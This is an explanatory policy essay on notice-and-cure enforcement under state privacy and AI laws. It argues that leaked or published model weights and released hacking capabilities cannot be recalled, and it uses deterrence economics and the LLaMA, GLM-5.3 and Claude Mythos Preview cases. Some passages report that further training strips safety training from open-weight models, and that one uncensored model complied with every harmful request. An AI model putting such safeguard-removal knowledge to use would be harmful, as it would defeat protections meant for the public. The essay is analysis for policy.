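# Notice-and-cure enforcement and AI harms that cannot be undone

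## What notice-and-cure enforcement is and which harms it cannot repair

Notice and cure is an enforcement rule that gives a company a chance to fix a violation before anyone can punish it. The enforcer, usually a state attorney general, first sends the company a written notice of the violation and cannot bring a penalty action until a cure period has passed. If the company fixes the problem in time, the matter normally ends. In American state privacy laws, the cure period is typically 30, 60 or 90 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clock Is Ticking on State Privacy Law Cure Provisions* (2025). Texas and Colorado have extended the rule to their artificial intelligence laws, each with a 60-day cure period.

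A company has a right to cure when the law requires the enforcer to wait. Several states grant that right only while a law is new and then leave the choice to the enforcer. Under New Hampshire's *Notice; Enforcement*, published by the state's General Court, the attorney general "shall" send a notice during 2025 and "may" send one afterwards, in both cases only if a cure is possible. Oregon's attorney general has been able to go straight to enforcement for any violation since January 1, 2026, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Are nonprofit entities provided notice of a violation* (2025). An enforcer with that choice can still give a confused shopkeeper time to cure and refuse it to a company whose mistake has already hurt people.

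### An ordinary case

Connecticut's Data Privacy Act took effect on July 1, 2023. It gives residents the right to see, correct and delete the data that companies hold on them and to opt out of its sale, and it requires companies to explain in a privacy notice how to use those rights. Until the end of 2024, the attorney general had to give companies sixty days to cure a violation if a cure was possible. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee* (2024), the office began by reviewing companies' privacy policies and found that some left out the Connecticut rights and some had broken links. In six months it sent ten notices about such faults to firms in retail, fitness, home improvement and other trades. Several firms quickly rewrote the page or repaired the link. The office followed up, sometimes because the first fix was inadequate,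 but a firm that cured everything within the sixty days owed no penalty.

The ticket seller TicketNetwork, by contrast, did not make its repairs in time. On November 9, 2023, the Connecticut Attorney General's office wrote to the company that its privacy notice was largely unreadable, left out key rights and contained broken request forms. The office's *Attorney General Tong Announces $85,000 Settlement with TicketNetwork* (2025) gives the deadline as January 8, 2024. TicketNetwork repeatedly reported repairs that it had not made. It finished them only in December 2024, according to the office's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026), and paid $85,000, which it would have avoided by making the same repairs before the deadline.

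Lawmakers often combine notice and cure with other tools, which work differently:

- A safe harbor protects a company from liability or penalties if it meets stated conditions, such as following an approved standard. No warning letter has to come first.
- A private right of action lets an affected person sue, sometimes for statutory damages, a fixed sum per violation that requires no proof of the size of the loss. Connecticut's act has none.
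- A civil penalty is money that a violator pays to the state, in Connecticut up to $5,000 for each willful violation, whether or not anyone receives compensation.
- An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it.
- Notice and takedown obliges a platform to remove content after a complaint. The complaint creates the duty, whereas a cure notice concerns a duty that the company has allegedly broken already.

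### The case for waiting

The usual reason for a cure period is that new laws are hard to read and companies need time to work out what they require. The advertising industry body NAI adds, in *Comparing U.S. Comprehensive State Privacy Laws*, that this leniency should eventually end, because by then firms should comply without waiting for a notice. Florida applies similar thinking to state regulation in general. Its statute *Notice of noncompliance; designation of minor violation of rules*, as published by the Florida Senate (2023), makes fines "secondary to the primary goal of attaining compliance". Agencies must first respond to a minor violation with a notice if the violator probably did not know the rule or how to follow it.

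Small firms have a stronger case than large ones for being given time to fix violations. Under amendments in force since July 2026, Connecticut's act covers businesses that process the data of more than 35,000 residents, down from 100,000, and any business that processes sensitive data. A firm of that size may have no privacy lawyer, so a letter listing its violations serves as free legal advice. Enforcers are also short of staff, and a letter takes far less of their time than a lawsuit. Only the attorney general can enforce the Connecticut act, and in early 2024 the office's privacy section had six full-time lawyers, who also reviewed about 1,800 data breach reports a year.

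Letters also seem to work quickly. Holland & Knight's *California Attorney General Previews Enforcement Strategy* (2021) reports that 75 percent of the California businesses that received a notice in the first year of enforcement acted to comply within the 30 days allowed. The rest were still inside their 30 days or under investigation. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025) records that the state had sent more than two dozen letters about privacy notices by April 2025 and that nearly all the recipients had taken steps to comply, though TicketNetwork's case took twenty months from first letter to settlement. Nobody knows how fast the same firms would have moved under threat of an immediate fine. Firms that have taken steps to comply may also not have finished, and in its first report the Connecticut office could not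 yet tell how many companies had fully cured. Still, a regulator whose main aim is to get web pages corrected has good reason to favor cure letters.

Most of the letters concern web pages. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke obtained ten cure letters from New Jersey through a public-records request. Its *Data Privacy Law Enforcement* (2026) reports that the letters contained 37 alleged violations, almost all about public disclosures and one about data security. All ten matters ended without further action. The sample leans toward easy cases, because New Jersey released only letters that companies had resolved, and the firm suspects that officials chose their targets by looking for visible faults in privacy notices. But Connecticut's lawyers describe a similar pattern. On children's privacy, they issued only two violation notices in about a year and relied more on requests for information,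 because many of the problems were complex, were not apparent from reading a document and were "not easily 'fixed.'"

Under the Florida Real Estate Commission's *Notification of Noncompliance*, a violation is minor, and so receives a notice instead of discipline, only if it causes no economic or physical harm and creates no significant threat of it. Many privacy statutes leave this distinction vague. The case for allowing time to cure is strongest when a violation has done little harm so far.

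### What a cure can restore

A cure can bring a company back into compliance, make people safe from then on, and put those already harmed back where they would have been without the violation. In everyday speech, people don't distinguish between these effects, which causes little trouble with ordinary violations.

Suppose a company refuses a customer's request to delete her data and doesn't explain how she can appeal. If it posts the explanation a month later, the company then complies, future customers will know how to appeal, and she can still appeal too. Now suppose a company leaves a database open and thieves copy it. Securing the database brings the company into compliance and helps prevent another theft, but it doesn't help the people whose data was already stolen.

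Disclosure failures can also cause harm that a cure does not repair. One California data broker sold personal information without providing the opt-out link the law required. It added the link after a notice from the attorney general, but, as Wyrick Robbins' *Worth the Wait?* points out, this did nothing about the sales already made. The attorney general's office had warned that a cure might require more than starting to comply, but in this case adding the link appears to have settled the matter.

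English judges have argued over the same ambiguity for decades, in disputes over contracts and leases that let a party remedy a breach before losing its rights. Lord Reid, in a 1974 case, took "remedy" to mean "cure so that matters are put right for the future". Under that reading, a breach can count as remedied even if it caused a permanent loss. A&O Shearman's *Capable of remedy* summarizes a dispute in which the company Esken complained that nobody had brought it certain business opportunities, which were now permanently lost. The court still held the breaches capable of remedy, because the key question was whether the other side could have put matters right for the future. Lord Justice O'Connor set a much stricter standard in the 1985 lease case *Expert Clothing Service and Sales Ltd v Hillgate House Ltd and Another*, requiring the tenant to put the landlord back, within a reasonable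 time, in the position he would have been in without the breach. In the same case, Lord Justice Slade asked whether the harm was "for practical purposes capable of being retrieved".

The practical test has prevailed. In 2025 the Court of Appeal held in *Kulkarni v Gwent Holdings* that even a very serious breach of contract may be curable, but it gave the disclosure of confidential information as an example of a breach that typically is not. Field writes in *When is a repudiatory breach 'capable of remedy'?* that nobody can restore confidentiality once it is lost. These rulings concern private contracts in another country and do not bind American attorneys general, but they offer a developed definition of an uncurable violation as one that nothing done afterwards can legally put right.

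### AI failures that outlast the fix

Three kinds of AI failure seem closer to a lost secret, which a company cannot recover after a notice, than to a missing web page, which it can add. One is a leak of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model, modify it and pass it on. Another is the release of a dangerous capability, such as when a developer gives the public a model that can break into computer networks. The third is mass distribution of harmful content, such as a fake sexual image of a real person that reaches millions of people before any platform removes it.

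How far such a failure can be reversed depends largely on who holds the copies. If a departing employee has the only stray copy of the weights, a court can order its return, though some doubt will remain about whether there was a second. A hosted model runs only on computers that its provider controls, so the provider can cut off access in minutes, but it cannot take back what users have already done or learned. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the provider cannot shut off those copies. The evidence on how much anyone has recalled in practice is mixed and needs separate treatment. Removing an image from the largest platforms prevents many future viewings but does not undo past ones. Irreversible harm means harm that no later action by the violator can undo at any realistic cost, even if the violator returns to full compliance. What counts as realistic is open to argument in borderline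 cases.

Whether a breach can be cured also depends on timing. Slade gave the example of a tenant who fails to insure a building. The tenant can cure that breach by buying a policy, but if the building burns down first, the breach is beyond remedy, even though the tenant's conduct has not changed. Similarly, a developer that stores its model weights on a poorly protected server can cure that failure by securing the server, but only until somebody copies the weights.

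### The argument in outline

The objection to cure periods for such failures is that a right to cure forgives violations once the company is back in compliance, even though some harms remain. For those harms, the right removes the company's reason to take care beforehand, which lawyers and economists call its ex ante incentive.

In *Mapping AI Policy*, a survey of regulatory options, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue that prevention is more valuable when a harm is difficult or impossible to reverse, and that a fast-moving harm may be over before any later remedy arrives. They grant that legislators writing preventive rules must guess the harms in advance and may forbid too much. Liability for damage falls between prevention and remedy because it responds to harm but also discourages it through the threat of having to pay, and a right to cure removes part of that threat.

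Each step is open to dispute. Forgiveness is rarely unconditional. In Connecticut and New Hampshire, the attorney general had to send a notice only if they judged a cure possible, so they could call a leak uncurable and go straight to court. But statutes often leave that test undefined. Bloomberg Law's *Navigating the CCPA's Notice and Cure Provision* noted that California's privacy law originally allowed a cure "in the event a cure is possible" without defining what would cure poor data security. The objection also has much less force against a statute that requires compensation as well as a cure. The English statute at issue in *Expert Clothing*, reprinted in the Estates Gazette's report of the case, requires the landlord's notice to demand a remedy if the breach allows one, and compensation in money in any case.

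It is hard to deny that some harms persist after a company complies, but easy to dispute whether a particular harm does, because that depends on whether copies remain. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a cure period removes the incentive to prevent harm. A company that escapes a penalty may still face lawsuits under other laws, angry customers and the cost of the incident itself. Where the penalty was small or detection was unlikely, a cure period takes away little incentive. How much remains has to be calculated.

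The short version also assumes, without saying so, that the notice arrives after the harm. If an official finds the badly protected server first, a cure letter may be the quickest way to get it locked, and the right to cure has then harmed nobody. So much depends on what enforcers can see from outside. They can read a company's privacy notice from their desks, but they cannot see its internal security that way. Connecticut's lawyers have a partial answer for children's services, where companies must assess the risks in writing and hand over the assessment on request. The lawyers insist that companies do the assessment before the risky activity begins, when any problems may still be curable.

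## What a right to cure does to a company's choices before the harm

How much a right to cure weakens a company's reasons to take care depends on what the company would have to pay without that right. Economists usually work this out with a model of deterrence from 1968. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of the original article) assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more that way than from any other use of their time and money, after weighing the punishment by the chance of a conviction. Becker meant the model to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, and others have since applied it to companies. In the version in *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000), a firm obeys a pollution rule if obeying costs no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection.

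The same reasoning gives a short formula for a safeguard against accidents. Let *c* be the cost of the safeguard, *p₀* the chance of a loss without it, *p₁* the chance of a loss with it, and *F* the penalty that follows a loss. A company that cares only about money buys the safeguard if

*c* < (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *F*

The right-hand side is the fall in the company's expected penalty. Damage to other people enters the formula only to the extent that the law makes the company pay for it through *F*.

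### A $5 million safeguard

A hypothetical AI developer keeps its model weights on a poorly protected server. For $5 million a year, it could cut the annual chance of a theft from 3 percent to 1 percent. A theft would do $2 billion of damage, all of it to other people. Cutting the chance by two percentage points would therefore prevent an expected $40 million of damage a year, eight times the price of the safeguard.

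If the state always fines the company $1 million after a theft, the safeguard saves the company two percent of that, or $20,000 a year, so the company leaves the server as it is. With a right to cure, the company owes nothing if it secures the server within 60 days of a notice, so the safeguard no longer saves it anything in penalties. The company would have to pay for the safeguard after a notice, but a 3 percent chance of a $5 million bill costs $150,000 on average, far less than paying $5 million now.

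In this example, the right to cure removes $20,000 of incentive, but the company needed $5 million to justify buying the safeguard. The penalty would have to reach $250 million before the safeguard paid for itself, or $500 million if investigators traced only half of all thefts to the company. A low penalty cap can therefore defeat deterrence even without a cure period, and a legislature that repealed the cure period but kept the $1 million cap would change almost nothing. The right to cure changes the company's decision when the penalty would otherwise have been large enough. With a $300 million penalty, the safeguard saves the company $6 million a year in expected penalties, so the company buys it unless it can avoid the penalty by curing the violation.

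Real companies have other reasons to protect their weights, which are valuable property. If a theft would cost this developer $250 million in lost business, it would break even on the safeguard without any law. But the people who decide may not bear the company's losses. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) argues that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement against both the company and the managers. It also shows that when deterrence is already weak, penalty discounts for companies that report themselves or set up compliance programs can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable. A right to cure is a similar discount, except that it rewards repair instead of reporting and removes the entire penalty.

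Very large penalties have drawbacks too. Heyes surveys models in which companies respond to heavier fines by spending more on lawyers or making their operations harder to inspect. If the fine for an oil spill is too heavy, a tanker captain may keep quiet and hope that nobody traces the oil, which delays the cleanup. After a theft of model weights there may be little to clean up, but an early report still gives other people time to strengthen their defenses. Some leniency for prompt reporting may therefore be justified, even when the original harm is permanent.

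### When the company cannot pay

Now suppose victims can sue and recover the full $2 billion. The safeguard then saves the company $40 million a year in expected damages, so the company buys it. A right to cure the state's $1 million penalty makes no practical difference, as long as the cure does not also block the lawsuits.

This works only if the company has $2 billion. If it is worth $100 million, it cannot lose more than that, and the safeguard saves it only $2 million a year. Courts could double the damages without changing its decision. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that considers building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build a plant it should not build, because it ignores losses it could never pay. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

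| What the company pays after a theft | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Does it buy the safeguard for $5 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million penalty | $20,000 | No |
| $1 million penalty, with a right to cure | $0 | No |
| $300 million penalty | $6 million | Yes |
| $300 million penalty, with a right to cure | $0 | No |
| Full damages of $2 billion | $40 million | Yes |
| Full damages, but the company is worth $100 million | $2 million | No |

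The table assumes that the company pays after any theft, however careful it was. Shavell finds that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took too little care. Under that rule, the safeguard removes the company's whole 3 percent risk of having to pay, instead of lowering it to 1 percent. A company worth $200 million would buy the safeguard under the negligence rule, where it cuts the expected payout by $6 million, but not under the table's rule, where it cuts it by $4 million. A company worth $100 million would not buy it under either rule.

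A rich parent company does not necessarily solve the problem. Heyes cites evidence from Ringleb and Wiggins that large American corporations put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, which protects the rest of the group. Shavell suggests extending liability to parties who can control the company, such as its parent, and also considers criminal penalties and compulsory insurance. Another remedy is to make the safety measure a condition of doing the risky activity. This works only if the regulator knows what to require and enforcement starts before the loss.

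### When an inspector gets there first

If an inspector finds the unprotected server before a thief does, the company faces a certain penalty for ignoring the notice instead of a small chance of one. Any penalty above $5 million is then enough to make the company install the safeguard, whereas a penalty that comes only after a theft would have to exceed $250 million. The right to cure may help at this stage, because the company can spend money on the repair instead of a court case. A single $1 million penalty would still be too small, but it would work if it recurred every month.

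A company that expects a notice can wait for it before adding a safeguard. Suppose inspectors visit once a year and the cure period is 60 days. A company that opens just after a visit can go without the safeguard for the twelve months until the next visit and the two months of the cure period. It saves about $5.8 million and adds about $47 million to the expected damage. Halving the gap between inspections would cut this maximum of 14 months by six months, while halving the cure period would cut it by one.

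If inspectors pick one company in ten at random each year, the average wait for a visit is about ten years. Nearly a quarter of the time, a theft happens before an inspection. The cure period matters less here than the inspections, but going without the safeguard for a 60-day cure period still adds about $6.6 million to the expected damage, which is more than a year of the safeguard costs. An enforcer who finds such a dangerous gap needs the power to order an immediate repair.

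Without a right to cure, the inspector could fine the company on the first visit for lacking the safeguard, even if nothing had been stolen. If the inspector is certain to visit each year, a fine just above $5 million gives the company a reason to install the safeguard beforehand. If the chance of a visit is one in ten, the fine has to exceed $50 million. Both fines are far below the $250 million that a penalty after a theft would have to reach, so more companies could afford them. These amounts are enough only if a visit reveals the missing safeguard.

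### Why regulators warn anyway

Many regulators let more or less every first violation go unpunished, although by this reasoning that should lead to widespread disobedience. Economists have tried to explain why the practice might work.

*The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2003) starts from the problem of an overstretched regulator. In its example, 1,000 firms must each spend $20,000 per period to comply with a rule. The regulator has $100,000 for prosecutions, and every dollar spent on a case produces two dollars of penalty. With ten violators, the regulator can spend $10,000 on each and impose a penalty of $20,000, which equals the cost of complying. With more than ten, the penalty per firm falls below $20,000, so breaking the rule becomes cheaper than obeying it, and in the next period every firm breaks it.

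Honest mistakes can make a regulator lose control. Nyborg and Telle assume that a firm trying to comply fails 0.8 percent of the time, so about eight firms fail in an average period. More than ten fail in 18 percent of periods, and the chance that the regulator stays in control for 15 periods is below 5 percent. If the regulator sends warnings first, a firm trying to comply faces prosecution only if it fails twice in a row, and the chance of losing control becomes practically zero.

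Firms in this model never gain by waiting for the warning. A warned firm still spends the $20,000, plus the cost of proving that it has complied. This result depends on inspections of every firm in every period and on a rule that keeps firms from saving money by delaying. Nyborg and Telle acknowledge that their conclusions may not hold if delay saves money or if detection is unlikely. The developer with the unprotected server saves about $417,000 a month by delaying, and an inspector may not come for years.

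The model also leaves out damage done between the violation and the repair. That is reasonable for the rules Nyborg and Telle mainly have in mind, such as requirements for internal audits and maintenance records, where a lapse may do little direct harm. The Norwegian pollution authority whose practice prompted their paper makes an exception to its warnings for extraordinarily severe cases. A few large AI developers are also unlikely to commit enough violations to overwhelm a prosecutor, although one well-funded defendant might use up the prosecutor's budget.

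Winston Harrington's 1988 model deals with why firms still seemed to comply with environmental rules much of the time, even though American officials seldom punished the violations they found and the fines were small. In Connecticut, according to the figures from Harrington that Heyes reports, about 800 violation notices a year led to 21 penalties, averaging $221.

Harrington answers that regulators can treat firms differently based on their records. In the simplest version, as Heyes explains it, a firm that passed its last inspection is in a good group, and a firm that failed is in a bad one. A firm in the good group that is now found in violation pays nothing but moves to the bad group, where another violation brings the maximum penalty. A firm in the bad group therefore has reason to comply both to avoid the penalty and to earn its way back to gentler treatment. This lets a regulator get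 some compliance even when the maximum penalty is so low that firms would ignore it if the regulator imposed it for every violation.

Firms in this simple version comply only while they are in the bad group, which is a problem when harm is irreversible. Complying half the time may be a decent result for a factory chimney, because half the smoke does less damage than all of it. But the developer with the unprotected server has a clean record, which puts it in the good group, and a single theft is enough to cause harm that cannot be undone. The laboratory evidence for the model is also mixed. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), participants moved between two such groups, and their compliance changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts.

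Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory Dealing*, explain the leniency as a trade. Suppose a firm faces two rules, each costing $15 to obey, and the maximum fine for breaking either is $10. If the regulator punishes every violation, the firm breaks both rules and pays $20 in fines. If the regulator offers to overlook one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm accepts and spends $15 to comply. Similarly, an attorney general might forgive a developer's faulty privacy notice if the developer secures its server.

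But the attorney general can make that trade only if forgiveness is optional, because a company with a right to cure both violations already has what the attorney general would offer. Harrington's two groups also stop working if the right renews with every new violation, because the company never reaches the point where a penalty is certain. These theories give much stronger support for letting enforcers choose whether to warn than for giving companies a right to cure.

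### Liability or rules set in advance

If penalties after the harm are too weak, a legislature can regulate the risky activity beforehand. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) gives four considerations for choosing between the two. For the developer with the poorly protected server, some favor regulation and others favor penalties after the harm.

One factor in choosing between liability and regulation is who knows more about the risk. The developer knows its own systems better than any official does, which favors liability, because liability leaves the choice of safeguards to the company. But a company worth $100 million could not pay for the harm, which favors regulation. So does the chance that the company escapes a lawsuit, since a thief may use a stolen model months later in another country, and the victims may never learn whose model it was. Administrative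 costs favor liability if losses are rare, because courts act only after a loss, while inspectors have to visit careful companies as well as careless ones.

Shavell concludes that activities that seriously endanger health or the environment should be regulated directly in important ways, but he does not treat this as a reason to abolish liability. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, he finds that neither method works properly alone, because regulators know too little and companies too often escape paying, so using both is generally better. A law could require a few basic protections for model weights, for instance, and leave developers liable for failures that lawmakers did not foresee.

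A right to cure weakens such a requirement. The statute may order the developer to protect its server from the first day, but if the only consequence of disobeying is a letter, the developer has little financial reason to comply until the letter arrives. The requirement was supposed to compensate for the weakness of penalties after the harm, but with a right to cure and no frequent inspections, it has much the same weakness.

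### The value of being able to change course

The calculations so far treat a permanent loss of $2 billion like any other loss of that size. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that calculations about irreversible decisions need a further adjustment, because someone who takes an irreversible step gives up the chance to act on what they learn later. Economists call the value of that chance option value, and a comparison of average gains and losses today leaves it out.

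Suppose the same developer considers publishing its model weights. There is a 97 percent chance that the model is safe and that publication brings the public $100 million in benefits, and a 3 percent chance that it has a dangerous capability and does $2 billion of damage. Publishing now brings an average gain of $37 million. But the developer could instead run the model on its own computers for a year while testers look for the dangerous capability. If the delay reduces the benefits of a safe model to $90 million, and the tests reliably show whether the model is safe, the developer can publish only if it is safe, for an average gain of about $87 million. Keeping the choice open for a year is therefore worth about $50 million.

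Notice and cure relies on learning about problems after the company has acted. That is often the most efficient way to get a web page right, but if a company has published a model's weights, an official's objection comes too late for the company to choose to withhold them.

Delay has option value only if it reveals something useful and someone is willing to act on it. If the tests caught only half of the dangerous models, waiting would still be better, with an average gain of about $57 million. If they caught none, the year's delay would cost the public about $10 million without preventing any harm.

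## Leaked and released model weights: what can be called back

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights only to approved researchers. A week later, anyone could download them. Meta tried to recall the copies, and enough time has passed to judge how well that worked.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it would grant access case by case to academics, governments, civil society groups and industry laboratories. The license barred commercial use in order to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Meta gave approved researchers the weights instead of running the model for them on its own computers, so the plan depended on every recipient keeping the files private.

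On March 3, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there was no central copy to delete. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. On March 6, Meta asked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to remove copies, and Hugging Face complied.

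Two weeks later, Meta sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice about a small program that downloaded the weights automatically (Meta, 2023). Meta named one project and said that most copies of it broke the law too. GitHub disabled all 403 of them by the next day. But these projects only helped people download the weights, and people who had already done so kept them.

By then, developers were building on the model. On March 10, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published free software for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. An unofficial copy of the smallest version later appeared on Hugging Face, where the page has shown 193,615 downloads in a single month. According to the page, the copy is only for people Meta has approved. One user can account for many downloads, but Meta clearly did not get its model back. On July 18, 2023, Meta released its successor, Llama 2, for anyone to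 download.

Suppose a law had required Meta to keep the weights from the public and given it 60 days after a notice to cure a violation. The table shows what Meta could have achieved, depending on when the notice arrived.

| Notice arrives | Events by then | What a cure could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Meta invites researchers to apply | Prevent the leak by offering only a hosted version, if Meta acts within 7 of its 60 days |
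| March 3 | The torrent appears | Stop sending out weights and get copies off large websites |
| March 6 | Meta contacts Hugging Face | The removals that Meta is already requesting |
| March 20 | Meta contacts GitHub | Remove download tools, but not the copies people have made |
| June 6 | Two US senators ask Meta what it has done to limit the damage | Very little. The deadline is August 5, after the release of Llama 2 |

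Meta made its known takedown requests within 18 days of the leak, without receiving a cure notice. If the law had accepted those requests as a cure, Meta would have finished six weeks before a deadline set on March 3 and owed no penalty, even though strangers would still have had the weights.

It is less clear how much harm the leak did. In *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), the senators warned of fraud, malware and harassment. Their examples of actual misuse were modest, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder, and they said the full scope of possible abuse remained to be seen. Meta permanently lost control of the weights, but there is little evidence that this led to a catastrophe.

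### Publishing the weights on purpose

A developer that publishes its weights has even less chance of recalling them than Meta had. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, under an MIT license, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That license lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the model, so Z.ai cannot tell websites, as Meta could, that their copies are unauthorized.

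A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. After an open-weight release, "these options are lost permanently", according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Safeguards inside the model do not solve the problem. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can alter them to remove this training. Researchers have tried to make such changes harder, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, found that a small amount of further training can undo these protections. Leaving dangerous topics out of the training data seems to work better, though the report considers methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models immature overall.

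Models with their safeguards removed are also easy to find. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* counted more than 6,000 on Hugging Face that had been modified with one recent method, up from about 600 in 2024. Some people have legitimate uses for them, such as security research and simulating terrorist attacks for the police. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards themselves, but this offers less protection once somebody has uploaded a version without them.

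Websites can take down the most blatant examples. In October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. A month later, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that the site still carried other models that their makers marketed for the same purpose.

A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model can publish a corrected version. A host can give that fix to all its users at once, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that a fix to an open-weight model works only if other developers choose to adopt it. Someone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old version. If a cure notice required only a corrected model, the developer could comply without removing the danger.

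The best time for a developer to take care is therefore before the first download. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen safety controls, while letting selected security partners use the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During those two weeks, Z.ai could still have decided not to release them.

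The safeguards could still be removed after the delay. Stokel-Walker reports that researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in September that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after they removed its restrictions. In a separate test, the model produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts.

### How much a leak or release adds

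The harm from a leak or release depends on what people could do without it. If an equally capable model is free to download, the new one adds little. Researchers therefore measure how many months the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking in mid-2026 as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the independent research group Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026.

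The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar in overall capabilities to a closed model from December 2025, and in hacking skills to one from February 2026.

These results are fairly consistent on the size of the gap, but not on whether it is shrinking. AISI's figures suggest that it is, while Epoch's measure of general capability shows an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026.

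In some areas, open-weight models may perform almost as well as closed ones. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other companies' open-weight models did about as well.

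Suppose thieves steal a leading closed model whose hacking skills are four to seven months ahead of those of any model that is free to download. Much of the extra damage would come in those months, before other attackers can get similar skills from a published model. A 60-day cure period would take up between 30 and 50 percent of that time. Nobody can recover the stolen copy, but speed still matters because the advantage it gives the thieves may be temporary.

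This calculation assumes that somebody will soon publish an equally capable model. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. If developers stopped publishing their most capable models, or governments barred them from doing so, a stolen copy could keep its advantage for years.

### Unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview

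One of those two models was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, and let only selected organizations use it because it could find and exploit software flaws. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, said that a small group in a private online forum gained access the same day. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for hacking.

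Bloomberg broke the story two weeks after the announcement, and Fortune (2026) repeated its report that the group still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating and, according to The Next Web, had no evidence that the access extended beyond one vendor's systems.

As long as the group had access to the model but not a copy of its weights, Anthropic could block the group without finding anyone's computer. A provider can also withdraw a hosted model from everybody, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 when the US government forced it to. Neither option exists for LLaMA or GLM-5.3.

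But if the group had asked Mythos to find unknown flaws in a bank's software, the group could have kept a list of them and used it after losing access. The provider may have records of such requests, which would let it warn the bank. The developer of a downloaded model has no such records, because the model runs on other people's machines.

The incident also shows how long a problem can last before anyone fixes it, since the group had access for about two weeks before the public heard of it. Better monitoring would have helped more than changing the length of the cure period.

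### The case against worrying about permanence

Some critics think trying to contain these capabilities is futile. In June 2026, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that nobody can now limit powerful AI hacking tools to well-meaning users. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could find many of the same software flaws without Mythos.

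Publishing a model adds less risk if something similar is already available, but developers can't all rely on this argument. If each one publishes because its rivals soon will, their releases together make similar models available, which is the condition each cites as its excuse. Even a few months' delay also helps defenders who use the time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar capabilities without safeguards.

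Open models can help defenders too. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued that small security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced tools, not just a few companies. This is a good argument for giving more defenders access, but a hosted model could serve many of them without giving everybody a permanent copy.

Defenders also have to get their fixes to users before attackers can exploit the flaws. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, but a flaw in human biology is much harder to fix than one in a browser. Whether defenders can make an old model harmless therefore depends on what the model can do.

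Models also lose value as better ones appear, and few attackers would choose the original LLaMA today. But an old copy can still do everything it could do on the day it leaked. It becomes less dangerous only if defenses against it improve, and releasing a stronger model does not improve them.

Open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it, and do safety research that a closed model does not allow. AISI also counts it as a benefit that the provider cannot change or withdraw the model. Because of this, a hospital that builds a system on downloaded weights can be sure that it will still work next year, but a developer also cannot stop a criminal from using the weights. These benefits are a strong argument against treating every open-weight release as a violation.

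The critics do not show that a developer can undo a leak or release, though they are often right that the added harm is smaller and shorter-lived than people fear.

### Who can reverse what

In each case, something remains reversible, though often not by the company that made the mistake.

| Failure | What someone can still reverse | By whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked weights | The leak itself | The developer or a court, by recovering every copy | Until a recipient passes the weights on, which took a week with LLaMA |
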